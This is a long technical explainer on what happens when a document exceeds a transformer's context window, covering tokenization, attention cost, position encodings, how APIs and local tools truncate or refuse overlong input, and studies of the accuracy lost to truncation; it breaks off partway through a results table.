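# What happens when a document is longer than a transformer's context window: truncation, splitting and lost context

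## What is a context window, and why is its size fixed?

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer can process only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers call this limit its context window and measure it in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 for tasks such as classification and search, has a window of 512 tokens, or about a page. The leading commercial models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

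Many documents are still longer than the window of the model processing them. The software around the model can then refuse the document, cut off the part that does not fit (truncation), divide the document into segments and run the model on each one (splitting), or replace some of the text with a summary. Unless the software refuses the document, the answer usually looks normal, even though the model never processed some of the text or never processed two related passages together. Google warns Gemini app users that exceeding the window can produce responses that ignore some of the uploaded content or miss connections within it.

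### Tokens

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a set vocabulary, called tokens, and replaces each one with a number. Common words are usually a single token, while rare ones break into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"). Capital letters and leading spaces also change the token, so "world" in the middle of a sentence and "World" at the start of one have different numbers.

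For ordinary English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 words. Pages are a looser measure. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, while Google equates a million tokens with up to 1,500 pages, or about 670 tokens a page. The two companies evidently assume different page lengths, so counting tokens is safer than counting pages when a document is close to a limit.

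The ratio of tokens to words also varies with the language and the tokenizer. Anthropic changed the tokenizer between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the same text became 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, believed this was the first such change in a Claude model. Both versions have a million-token window, but at the upper end of that range, Opus 4.7's window holds only as much text as about 740,000 Opus 4.6 tokens.

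### Self-attention and its cost

The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Part of each layer works on every token separately. The other part, self-attention, is the only place where information moves between tokens. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", self-attention lets the vector for "it" take on information from "trophy", but only if "trophy" is inside the window.

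The calculation has four steps:

1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights. This produces three new vectors for the token: a query, a key and a value.
2. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the input, including its own. The result is one score per pair. The layer divides every score by √d, where d is the length of a key vector, because dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors.
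3. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The token's new vector is the average of all the value vectors, using those weights.

If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one row per token, the whole operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

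The term QKᵀ takes the most computation. With n tokens, it has n rows and n columns, so it contains n² scores. An input of 512 tokens makes 262,144 pairs. An input of 8,192 tokens is 16 times as long and makes 67,108,864 pairs, 256 times as many. The smaller BERT repeats this calculation 144 times for every input, because each of its 12 layers has 12 parallel copies of self-attention. At 1,048,576 tokens, a single copy would involve about 1.1 trillion pairs. Models that write text need only about half of the pairs, since each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, but the number still grows with the square of the input's length.

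The total computation grows more slowly than the number of token pairs, because the work on individual tokens grows only in proportion to length. By a rough count for a model of BERT's dimensions, comparing pairs and averaging their values takes up about a tenth of the arithmetic at 512 tokens and nearly two-thirds at 8,192. The total arithmetic increases about 40 times for 16 times as much text.

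Prices reflect this only loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the input price for the entire request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's *Context windows* lists standard pricing for requests of any length on its million-token models.

### Memory during generation

A language model writes text one token at a time, using self-attention over all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens' keys and values at every step, the software keeps them in memory in a key-value cache. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, but each token takes up a lot of memory.

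For example, Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers. In each layer, every token has a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each, and a number normally takes up two bytes. A single token therefore needs 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or half a mebibyte. The model's full window of 4,096 tokens needs 2 gibibytes. A window of 1,048,576 tokens would need 512 gibibytes, about seven times the memory of an 80-gigabyte data-centre processor, while the model's weights take up only about 13 gigabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, but every conversation still needs its own cache, so a company that serves thousands of users at once has a financial reason to limit the window even if the model can handle a longer one.

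### Positions, and what happens one token past the limit

Self-attention as described above does not use word order. Shuffling the input would leave each token's vector unchanged, so BERT could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". A transformer therefore needs a way to encode positions, and the method determines what happens when a text exceeds the limit.

BERT uses a table with 512 rows, one for each position, and learns the numbers in them during training. The model adds the first row to the vector of the first token, the second row to that of the second, and so on. If a program passes 513 tokens to the model, it crashes with an indexing error because the table has no row 513, unless other software has shortened the text first. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has the same kind of table with 1,024 rows.

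Other methods compute positions from a formula and never run out of rows. The transformer of 2017 used sine and cosine waves, and its designers suggested that this might let a model handle longer texts than those in its training. Many later models use rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two rotated pairs depends only on the difference between their angles. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, with R for the rotation, this gives:

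(Rₘq)ᵀ(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk

The score depends on position only through n − m, the distance between the two tokens. The formula is defined for any distance, so a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens will process a 4,097th token without an error.

The model's weights, however, come from training on shorter distances. The pairs rotate at different speeds. In a common configuration, with 128 numbers in each query, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full circle. If the model was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turned by at most about 27 degrees during training. At twice that distance it reaches 54 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. The model still computes a score, but it hasn't learned to produce meaningful scores at such angles. Each layer then passes its distorted vectors to the next, and the output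 gets worse, sometimes becoming nonsense.

*Train Short, Test Long*, a 2021 paper by Ofir Press, Noah Smith and Mike Lewis, measured this decline. They trained language models of 247 million parameters on 512-token passages from Wikipedia, each with a different position method, and then tested them on longer passages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the words that come next, and which extra context should reduce. With the sine and cosine waves of 2017, perplexity improved for only about 20 tokens past the training length and began to worsen after about 50. Rotary encoding gave improvements for up to about 200 extra tokens, and a relative method from Google's T5 model for about 600. The paper's own method, which lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, continued to work on much longer passages. These models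 were small by today's standards, and developers have since found ways to adapt models to longer texts, so the exact distances are of historical interest. But the results show that a position formula with no upper limit did not give a model an unlimited window.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

People use "context window" to mean the architecture's limit, the length of the text sequences used to train a model, or the maximum length a product allows. These three lengths can differ for the same model.

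An architectural limit, such as the 512 rows in BERT's table, is built into the model and can't be exceeded without altering it. Models with rotary encoding have no such limit, and for them the training length matters most. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can exceed that length by changing a setting, but this causes the kind of degradation that Press, Smith and Lewis measured. Raising the training length properly requires further training on longer texts or adjusting the position encoding, and often both.

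Whoever runs the model sets the software limit, which can be far lower than what the model can handle. Claude Opus 4.6 has a million-token window for developers who use Anthropic's programming interface. On paid plans, according to Anthropic, the same model has 500,000 tokens in the chat product and 200,000 in Cowork. In the coding tool Claude Code, users can select the full million. As of April 2026, Google listed windows for its Gemini app of 32,000 tokens for people without a plan, 128,000 for the cheapest plan and a million for the two more expensive ones. By Google's own measure of a page, 32,000 tokens is about 48 pages, so a 100-page report is too long for a free user's window but fits in any subscriber's.

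Software can also impose limits in other units. Anthropic allows up to 600 images or PDF pages per request to its million-token models, and warns that a request with many images or large documents may hit a size limit before the token limit.

### What has to fit in the window

BERT is an encoder model. It turns text into vectors, which other software uses to label the text or find similar texts. Because BERT doesn't generate text, its window holds only input. BERT adds a marker at the beginning and another at the end, which leaves 510 of the window's 512 tokens for a single text, or roughly 380 English words.

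Generative models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini write text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the context for the next, so input and output share the window. OpenAI divides GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens into at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. The limit for a document is therefore lower than the full window by 128,000 tokens, or close to 100,000 words.

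Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before the visible answer. The user may never see this reasoning, but it counts as output and takes up space in the window. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reports that input, reasoning and output all share a window of 1,048,576 tokens. For Claude, Anthropic also counts the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message, the descriptions of any tools such as web search, and the results those tools return. A document of 950,000 tokens would fit in a million-token Claude model but leave 50,000 tokens for everything else, which is less than the maximum of 128,000 tokens that the current models can write in one response when there is room.

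### Window sizes since 2018

| Release | Model | Window in tokens | Approximate English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT (encoder) | 512 | 380 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 | 770 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | 1,500 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, standard version | 8,192 | 6,100 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
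| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 1,050,000 | 790,000 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 790,000 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 790,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |

Context windows grew unevenly. Google's *Long context* gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a window of two million tokens, about twice that of Google's current flagship. Other companies took longer to reach a million. Google Cloud's *Claude Opus 4* lists 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's top model of May 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* gives GPT-5.2 a window of 400,000 tokens. OpenAI increased this to 1.05 million in GPT-5.4, which AI Productivity dates to 5 March 2026.

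Since then the leading models' context windows have stayed near a million tokens. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same window size for it as GPT-5.4 had in March. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for all four of the company's latest models, from Fable 5.2 down to the small and cheap Haiku 5.5.

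The context windows of encoder models have grown much less. ModernBERT, which Answer.AI and LightOn released with academic partners in December 2024 as a successor to BERT, has a window of 8,192 tokens. Plenty of software still relies on 512-token models. One product can combine an encoder that searches a collection a page at a time with a generative model that has a million-token window and answers questions from the passages the search returns.

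## What happens to text that does not fit, and why is there often no error?

The software around a language model usually counts the tokens before the model runs, and the software's developers decide what happens when there are too many. The table shows the main possibilities for a ten-page document and a window that holds six pages.

| Response | What the model processes |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing; the sender gets an error |
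| Cut the end | Pages 1–6 |
| Cut the beginning | Pages 5–10 |
| Cut the middle | Pages 1–3 and 8–10 |
| Select | The six pages that a search program ranks highest, such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 10 |
| Split | Pages 1–6 in one run, pages 7–10 in another |

Chat software can also drop whole messages, usually the oldest, so that every remaining message stays complete.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers*, give formulas for three of these methods. They write a document of n tokens as X = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the model's limit as t tokens. A function g turns X into something the model can process:

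- Truncation: g(X) = (x₁, …, xₜ)
- Splitting: g(X) = {s₁, …, sₗ}, where X = s₁ ∪ … ∪ sₗ
- Selection: g(X) = (sᵣ₁, …, sᵣₖ), where k ≤ l

Each s is a segment of at most t tokens. Truncation keeps the first t tokens and loses the other n − t. Splitting keeps the whole document, but the model runs on each segment separately, so self-attention can't connect a token in s₁ with a token in s₂. Selection uses a search program to pick the k most relevant of these segments, which must fit in the window together. This works if a few segments contain all the evidence, meaning the parts of the document that a correct answer depends on.

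The truncation formula covers only cuts at the end, which are the most common. A more general version keeps the first a tokens and the last t − a:

g(X) = (x₁, …, xₐ, xₙ₋ₜ₊ₐ₊₁, …, xₙ)

If a = t, this cuts the end, and if a = 0, it cuts the beginning. Any value in between cuts the middle.

### Encoder models

The tokenizers in Transformers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face, do not shorten text by default. When a text is too long for the model, the tokenizer still passes on all the tokens, which makes BERT crash. It also logs a warning about indexing errors, but only for the first such text. Developers usually prevent the crash by switching on truncation, which removes the end of the text unless they choose to remove the beginning instead. This also stops the warning, because the shortened text fits.

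Sentence Transformers is a library for computing embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole pieces of text so that software can find similar ones. According to Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings*, the library automatically cuts off any tokens beyond a model's maximum length. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model popular for search, the maximum is 256 tokens, although the model's configuration file gives 512. The architecture has 512 positions, but the developers chose 256 because of the texts they used in training, and the library follows the lower number. A developer who relies on the configuration file and splits documents into 500-token segments will lose nearly half of each segment.

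This model turns every text into 384 numbers, however long the text is. Its 256-token limit includes two markers, which leaves room for about 190 English words. If two reports open with the same 190 words, such as a standard cover page and disclaimer, their embeddings are identical and a search program can't tell the reports apart.

### Embedding services

Companies that sell embeddings as an online service also differ in how they handle overlong text by default. Cohere's *Embed API (v2)* has three settings: END, the default, discards the end of the text; START discards the beginning; and NONE returns an error. NVIDIA offers the same settings for one of its embedding models, but the default is NONE. Voyage AI's *Text embedding models* lists truncation as the default and an error as the alternative.

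OpenAI's embedding service returns an error if a text exceeds 8,192 tokens, the maximum stated in OpenAI's *Create embeddings*. *Embedding texts that are longer than the model's maximum context length* (OpenAI, 2023) demonstrates the error with a text of 10,001 tokens, then gives developers code for truncating or splitting the text themselves.

According to Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings*, a request to Google's service can contain up to 250 texts. If the request exceeds 20,000 tokens in total, the service returns an error, but if a single text exceeds 2,048 tokens, the service "silently" drops the excess. By default, a 5,000-token document, which OpenAI's service would accept whole, loses 59% of its text. Developers can get an error instead by switching off a setting described in Google Cloud's *TextEmbeddingPredictionParams*.

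Google Cloud's *TextEmbedding* includes a "truncated" field with every result that is set to true if the service shortened the text. However, the developer's program can store the embedding without checking this field. Cohere's reference page lists no such dedicated field.

### Services for generative models

A conversation gets longer with every message, so even short messages will eventually fill the window. OpenAI's Responses API, which developers' programs use to access its models, has a truncation setting with two values. With "disabled", the default, the API rejects an overlong request with error code 400, the standard web code for a faulty request. With "auto", it drops items, such as messages, from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. An earlier description in OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation* said that "auto" dropped items from the middle. If a user states their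 requirements in the first message, dropping items from the beginning removes those requirements first, while dropping items from the middle could keep them.

In 2025, developers complained in the forum thread *Documentation issues* that OpenAI had not explained how much text the "auto" setting removes or at what length it starts. One asked for a truncation warning in the response.

According to user reports from early 2026, "auto" can cut text that fits. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that any input of more than about 75,000 tokens shrank to about 72,000. The developer tried several models and gave an example with GPT-5.2, which has a window of 400,000 tokens. A second user reproduced the problem with OpenAI's token-counting tool, which counted a text of 700,146 characters as 136,958 tokens with "disabled" and 72,002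 with "auto".

The second user then divided a similar text into separate messages. Two messages of about 68,000 tokens each passed in full. When one message had 77,951 tokens, the total fell by 5,949, which would bring that message down to 72,002. The limit therefore seems to have applied to each message rather than to the whole input. These are two users' tests, with published figures only for GPT-5.2, and they do not show which part of the text was cut. As of its last post, in March 2026, the thread contained no official explanation. The first developer's response arrived without an error, and the only sign of the cut was its token count.

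Anthropic's API returns error 400, with the message "prompt is too long", whenever the input alone exceeds a model's window. If the input fits but leaves too little room for the longest answer the developer has allowed, models older than Claude 4.5 reject the request by default. Newer models start writing, and if they reach the end of the window, they stop and return the incomplete answer with the reason "model_context_window_exceeded", which the calling program can check. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai may instead drop the oldest messages first.

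Cohere's automatic setting cuts text by relevance instead of position. According to Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, the service splits the documents in a request into segments, ranks them and drops the least relevant text until the rest fits. It never drops the last few messages of the conversation, and it returns an error if these don't fit alongside a single document. For Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, Cohere lists a different setting, which drops parts of the chat history and documents but keeps the rest in order. The same request can therefore lose different passages depending on where the developer bought access to the model.

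### Models on a personal computer

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Because a longer window takes up more memory, Ollama sets its own limit, which can be far below the model's. Ollama's *Context length* gives these defaults:

| Graphics memory | Default window in tokens |
|---|---|
| Under 24 GiB | 4,000 |
| 24–48 GiB | 32,000 |
| 48 GiB or more | 256,000 |

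Most home computers are in the lowest group. The same page recommends at least 64,000 tokens for coding, web search and agents, which is 16 times the default for those computers. Ollama's *FAQ* still gives 4,096 tokens as the default for everyone, and an older version gives 2,048, so advice found online may describe an earlier default. Docker's *Configuration options* also lists 4,096 tokens as the default for one of the two engines in its tool for running models, while the other engine uses the full context length from the model's training.

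When a chat is too long, Ollama drops the oldest messages and tries to keep the developer's standing instructions, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on running models locally. Ollama records this only in a detailed log that is off by default. If a single prompt is too long, Ollama removes some of its tokens and writes a warning to the server's log. The response to the calling program includes the number of prompt tokens, but Ollama's *api* (2025) lists no field that reports a cut.

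Several users have described the results. In *Long prompts and/or system prompts being clipped or ignored when using chat_ollama*, mark-andrews (2025) gave Llama 3.3 more than 1,500 words of instructions for marking a student essay of similar length. The model seemed to ignore the instructions and respond mainly to the reference list, which comes at the end of an essay. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same task well. The user tried to raise the limit to 8,192 tokens through the package that connected to Ollama, but this made no difference.

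*Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*, a report by another user, giocomai, describes a similar problem with mall, a text-analysis package for the programming language R. Ollama kept only 2,048 of the prompt's 8,923 tokens (23%). The user asked for keywords about electricity but got a summary of the text. The cut was recorded only in the server's log, which mall users have no reason to check.

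### How an instruction disappears

*Ollama truncating input prompt context size* includes a log entry from October 2025 that lets us follow one prompt from start to finish. The user, joelam33-coder, had connected Ollama to RAGFlow, a program that answers questions from a collection of documents.

1. RAGFlow put together a prompt of 4,339 tokens, with instructions near the start.
2. The user had set RAGFlow's limit to 8,192 tokens, so RAGFlow sent the prompt in full. It did not pass this limit on to Ollama.
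3. Ollama was running the model, Gemma 3 4B, with its default window of 4,096 tokens, so the prompt was 243 tokens too long. According to the log, Ollama kept the first 4 tokens. In the general formula above, n = 4,339, t = 4,096 and a = 4, which means that Ollama removed tokens 5 to 247 and kept everything from token 248 onwards.
4. The missing 243 tokens correspond to about 180 English words, enough for a full set of instructions. In a program like RAGFlow, these typically tell the model to answer only from the passages provided.
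5. The model received 4,096 valid tokens and wrote an answer. The user reported that it made things up, and blamed the missing instruction.
6. Ollama wrote a warning to the server's log. Anyone asking questions in RAGFlow would have seen only the answer.

The prompt was only 6% over the limit, and Gemma 3 4B can process about 30 times as much text. The user avoided the problem by creating a copy of the model in Ollama with a window of 8,192 tokens.

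The shortened prompt also filled the entire window, leaving no room for an answer. Ollama's "shift" option handles this by dropping more of the earlier text while the model is writing, instead of returning an error.

### Uploaded files

In chat and office assistants, a separate program extracts the text from the user's file before the model receives it. The program may pass on all of the text, truncate it, or store it in segments and pass on only those that match the question. The attachment looks the same to the user in each case, so it confirms that the upload worked but not that the model received the whole text.

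How the user supplies a document can matter too. One user of the chat assistant from Mistral, a French AI company, reported that a document of about 243,000 characters was cut off without warning after roughly 45,000 when the user uploaded it or gave a link to it. The same text arrived in full when the user pasted it into the chat. This is a single account, and Mistral may have changed the product since, but the full paste shows that the model's context window did not cause the cutoff.

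### Why the result looks normal

A model can process any sequence of tokens within its limit. The first 512 tokens of a novel are as valid an input as a complete 512-token letter, and nothing in the input shows that more text existed, so the model runs without an error.

The output also has its usual form. A classifier that sorts complaints into five categories returns five probabilities that add up to 1, whether it processed the whole complaint or only the first page, and a generative model still writes fluent sentences. Even a malfunction can go unnoticed. In *Ollama version doesn't properly truncate tokens to 512 max*, shuaiscott reported that one embedding model in Ollama produced all-zero embeddings for overlong texts. A database can store such an embedding like any other because it has the right number of entries.

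The model can't report the gap because it never received the missing text. If the software cuts the page containing a contract's termination clause and everything after it, the model receives the same input as it would for a contract that ended on the page before. When a user asks about termination, the model may answer that the contract doesn't mention it, which is true of the text it received. A generative model might point out that a text stops mid-sentence, but a cut between paragraphs or the loss of a whole message leaves no such clue.

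Most AI products also consist of several programs, and the user may never see a warning from one of them. Developers can even make software respond to an error by dropping text without telling the user. Casimirri proposed such a change for Compass, a MongoDB database tool, in *Retry without schema on PROMPT_TOO_LONG and MESSAGE_TOO_LONG*. After an error about an overlong prompt, Compass would resend the request without the schema, the description of the database's fields. A model could still write a database query from what remained, but it would have to guess the field names. The proposal is still listed as unresolved.

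### Arguments for cutting and for refusing

Automatic truncation keeps a service running. If a company computes embeddings for 100,000 documents overnight, one overlong document can stop the whole job unless someone has planned for the error. A contributor to LangChain, a library for building applications with language models, raised this point in a change co-authored by its founder, Harrison Chase. The contributor found it hard to estimate each document's token count beforehand and preferred to handle overlong documents separately rather than interrupt the run. The change let developers choose where to cut Cohere's embedding inputs, but left truncation off by default.

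The excess text is also often irrelevant. News articles put the main facts first, and the opening messages of a long chat may have nothing to do with the latest question. Dong and colleagues note that when the crucial information comes early, a model trained on truncated texts can be fast and accurate, and sometimes outperforms more complicated methods.

They also point out that important information tends to be spread evenly through longer documents, so a cut is more likely to remove some of it. A model asked to extract a date or a clause, for example, cannot find it if the software has dropped that part of the text. General-purpose software applies the same rule to every text, whether the evidence is at the start or at the end. An application's developer is more likely to know where the evidence is, and an error gives them the chance to choose which part to keep.

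A good error message also makes that choice easier. Modular's *PromptTooLongError*, part of a toolkit for running models, reports the prompt's length and the limit, so a program can shorten the text and try again. llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running models, gradually moved towards clear refusals. Older versions of its server cut an overlong prompt by half, according to prfd in *server : avoid breaking KV cache when prompt >= n_ctx*. Later versions returned an error, but when answers were sent piece by piece, the error came with status code 200, which normally means success. llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* changed the code to 400 and called the old behaviour "very confusing".

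For software that processes documents, refusing text that is too long is the better default. A developer can handle an error in a few lines of code, whereas a silent cut can distort results for months before anyone notices. Cutting makes more sense in open-ended chat, because a refusal would end the conversation and the user can usually repeat a detail that has been dropped. Software that cuts text can still report it, as Google's embedding service does.

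A notice can also go to the model. According to a user report titled *Content truncated - full output available in response*, Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for developers, shortens long results from external tools and adds a line stating that content is missing. The model can then take the gap into account, but the user complained because the application needed some of the missing data.

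## How much accuracy does truncation cost?

The loss of accuracy depends on what the missing text contained. If software shortens a 2,048-token report to its first 512 tokens, the cut does no harm when the answer is in the opening paragraph, but if the answer is on the last page, the model must answer without the relevant text. Measured losses range from almost nothing to about 70% of a model's score.

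### A model of the loss

Suppose that a document has N tokens and the software keeps L of them. If the answer depends on one short piece of evidence, and this piece is equally likely to be anywhere in the document, it survives with probability L/N. If the answer depends on k pieces in unrelated places, the probability s that they all survive is about:

s = (L/N)ᵏ

Let a be the model's accuracy when it has the evidence and g its accuracy when it has to guess. Its expected accuracy on shortened documents is then:

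s·a + (1 − s)·g

Subtracting this from a gives the cost of the cut:

(1 − s)(a − g)

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the evidence. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing gets 20% right. The software keeps 512 of the document's 2,048 tokens.

| Pieces of evidence needed | Chance that all survive | Expected accuracy | Cost in percentage points |
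|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 52.5 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 24.4% | 65.6 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 21.1% | 68.9 |

Real documents often depart from these assumptions. Truncation usually keeps or removes two pieces of evidence in the same paragraph together, so the chance of keeping both stays close to 25%. Some documents also repeat the evidence. If a document has three scattered copies and any one is enough, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, and expected accuracy rises to about 60%.

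The last formula also implies that truncation lowers a good model's accuracy more than a poor model's, because the poor model is already close to chance.

In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) tested these ideas on Laya, a small encoder model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya's default window of 512 tokens also has to hold the question and the options, which left 444 to 485 tokens for the text in these tests. They took 177 short passages, most of them 20 to 60 tokens long, and placed each one at various positions in an 1,800-token document otherwise made up of office notices. They also varied the window size.

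When the passage was outside the window, Laya answered 26.4% of questions correctly, against 27.0% for random guessing, but its guesses were far from random. On documents with no evidence, it gave the same answer to a question about sentiment 91% of the time. Its accuracy without evidence therefore depended on how often its most common answer was right. That accuracy was 21% for sentiment and 42% for urgency, although both questions had three options. In practice, g can be well above or below one divided by the number of options.

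Laya's accuracy was 38.5% when the passage was inside the window, and losing that evidence lowered it by 12 percentage points. A version that the researchers had trained further on long documents scored 68.4% with the passage and 27.2% without it, a drop of 41 points.

The better version's accuracy at the default window size was 75.1% for passages that began at token 400 and 27.7% for those that began at token 500. If the cut went through the passage, the loss was partial:

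| Share of the passage inside the window | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 100% | 76% |

The amount of text removed did not by itself affect accuracy. With the passage 100 tokens from the start, accuracy stayed at 67% as the documents grew from 400 to 2,000 tokens, even though the software discarded up to 1,600 tokens. Because these documents are artificial, the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well Laya would do on real ones.

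### The beginning, the end or both?

Early research on BERT often found that truncation reduced accuracy only slightly. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of shortening documents before the model sorted English film reviews into positive and negative, and Chinese news articles into six topics. The table gives the error rates.

| Part kept | Film reviews (IMDb) | News articles (Sogou) |
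|---|---|---|
| First 510 tokens | 5.63% | 2.58% |
| Last 510 tokens | 5.44% | 3.17% |
| First 128 and last 382 tokens | 5.42% | 2.43% |

For reviews, keeping the end worked slightly better than keeping the beginning, perhaps because reviewers often finish with their verdict. For news, keeping the beginning worked better. Keeping both the beginning and the end gave the lowest error rate in each collection, but on the 25,000 test reviews it made only 5 fewer errors than keeping the end alone.

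These differences are small partly because most of the documents didn't need cutting. Only 13% of the reviews and 46% of the news articles had more than 512 tokens. If the whole difference between keeping the beginning and keeping the end came from these long documents, it would be about 1.5 percentage points among long reviews and 1.3 among long news articles. An average over all documents can understate the loss on the truncated ones.

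The contrast between reviews and news is clearer when more text is cut. According to *DocBERT* (2019), lowering BERT's maximum input length hurt its performance only slightly on Reuters news, possibly because the articles are short, but drastically on IMDb reviews. With a limit of 256 tokens, BERT did worse on the reviews than a much smaller model of an older type.

*Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) tested even shorter excerpts of Indonesian news articles. The first 70 tokens gave a classification score of 91.93, the last 70 gave 89.86, and 35 from each end gave 91.88. The study also compared the excerpts with summaries made of sentences taken from the articles. The first 70 tokens matched in 12,988 of 13,448 cases and the last 70 in only 1,401. The last 70 tokens missed about 90% of the summary material but scored only about two points lower than the first 70. A model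 can classify a match report as sport without its main facts, because players' names and scores appear throughout.

### Why news makes truncation look harmless

Truncating news articles does little harm to a classifier's accuracy because journalists put the most important facts at the top, which Dong and colleagues call lead bias, and because almost any paragraph is enough to identify the topic. In the formula, s is close to 1 when the end is cut, however long the article is.

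Other popular test collections have a similar bias. In *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, Park, Vyas and Shah (2022) found that BERT, reading only the first 512 tokens, often matched or beat more complicated models that processed more text. One of their collections consisted of EU laws, whose first two sections carry most of the information needed to assign subject labels. When the researchers reversed the section order, BERT's score fell from 73.09 to 70.53. The drop was modest, but the average law had only about 700 tokens, so most of the text still fitted within the limit.

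Park and colleagues made a harder test by joining two book summaries into one document and asking for the labels of both books. On single summaries, BERT scored 58.18 and Longformer, a model with a 4,096-token window, scored 56.53. On pairs, BERT fell to 52.24 and Longformer rose to 57.76. When BERT was given up to 512 tokens of randomly chosen sentences in addition to the first 512 tokens, its score rose to 56.58. BERT had done well on single summaries because it usually received most of the text, and it lost that advantage when half of the evidence was towards the end of the document.

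*Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 20 models that rank documents by how well they answer a search query. On standard collections, models that processed longer texts beat versions limited to the first 512 tokens by at most 5%. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web pages, the researchers estimated that 85.9% of relevant passages started within the first 477 tokens. The average page has about 1,400 tokens, so if the passages were spread evenly, only about a third would start there.

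To remove this bias, Boytsov and colleagues built a new collection in which no relevant passage started before token 512. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the right document comes first, half a point if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on. Without further training, the models limited to 512 tokens scored between 0.015 and 0.021, below the 0.052 from shuffling the documents at random. Training on the new collection raised their scores to about 0.09, while the best model given more of the text reached 0.419 or higher.

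Truncation loses little accuracy on MS MARCO and on news because the evidence is usually in the part that remains, so these results are a poor guide to its effect on contracts or medical records.

### Hospital records and court cases

*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (Dai, Darkner and colleagues, 2022) included two collections with much longer documents. MIMIC-III contains discharge summaries from intensive care, and the model had to assign each one codes from a list of the 50 most common diagnoses and procedures. ECtHR contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model had to predict which articles of the human rights convention an applicant claimed a state had violated. The other two collections were Hyperpartisan, in which the model identifies politically extreme news articles, and 20 News, a set of online discussion posts on 20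 topics.

The researchers gave a model three selections of 512 tokens: the first 512, a random 512, and the 512 with the highest TF-IDF scores. TF-IDF favours words that are frequent in one document but rare in the others. They compared the model's performance on these selections with that of Longformer and a hierarchical model, both of which could process 4,096 tokens. The hierarchical model processes segments separately and then combines the results. For MIMIC-III and ECtHR, the table gives the micro-F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model found. The other two rows give accuracy.

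| Collection | Average tokens | First 512 | Random 512 | TF-IDF 512 | Longformer | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 2,737 | 56.1 | 51.1 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| ECtHR | 2,532 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
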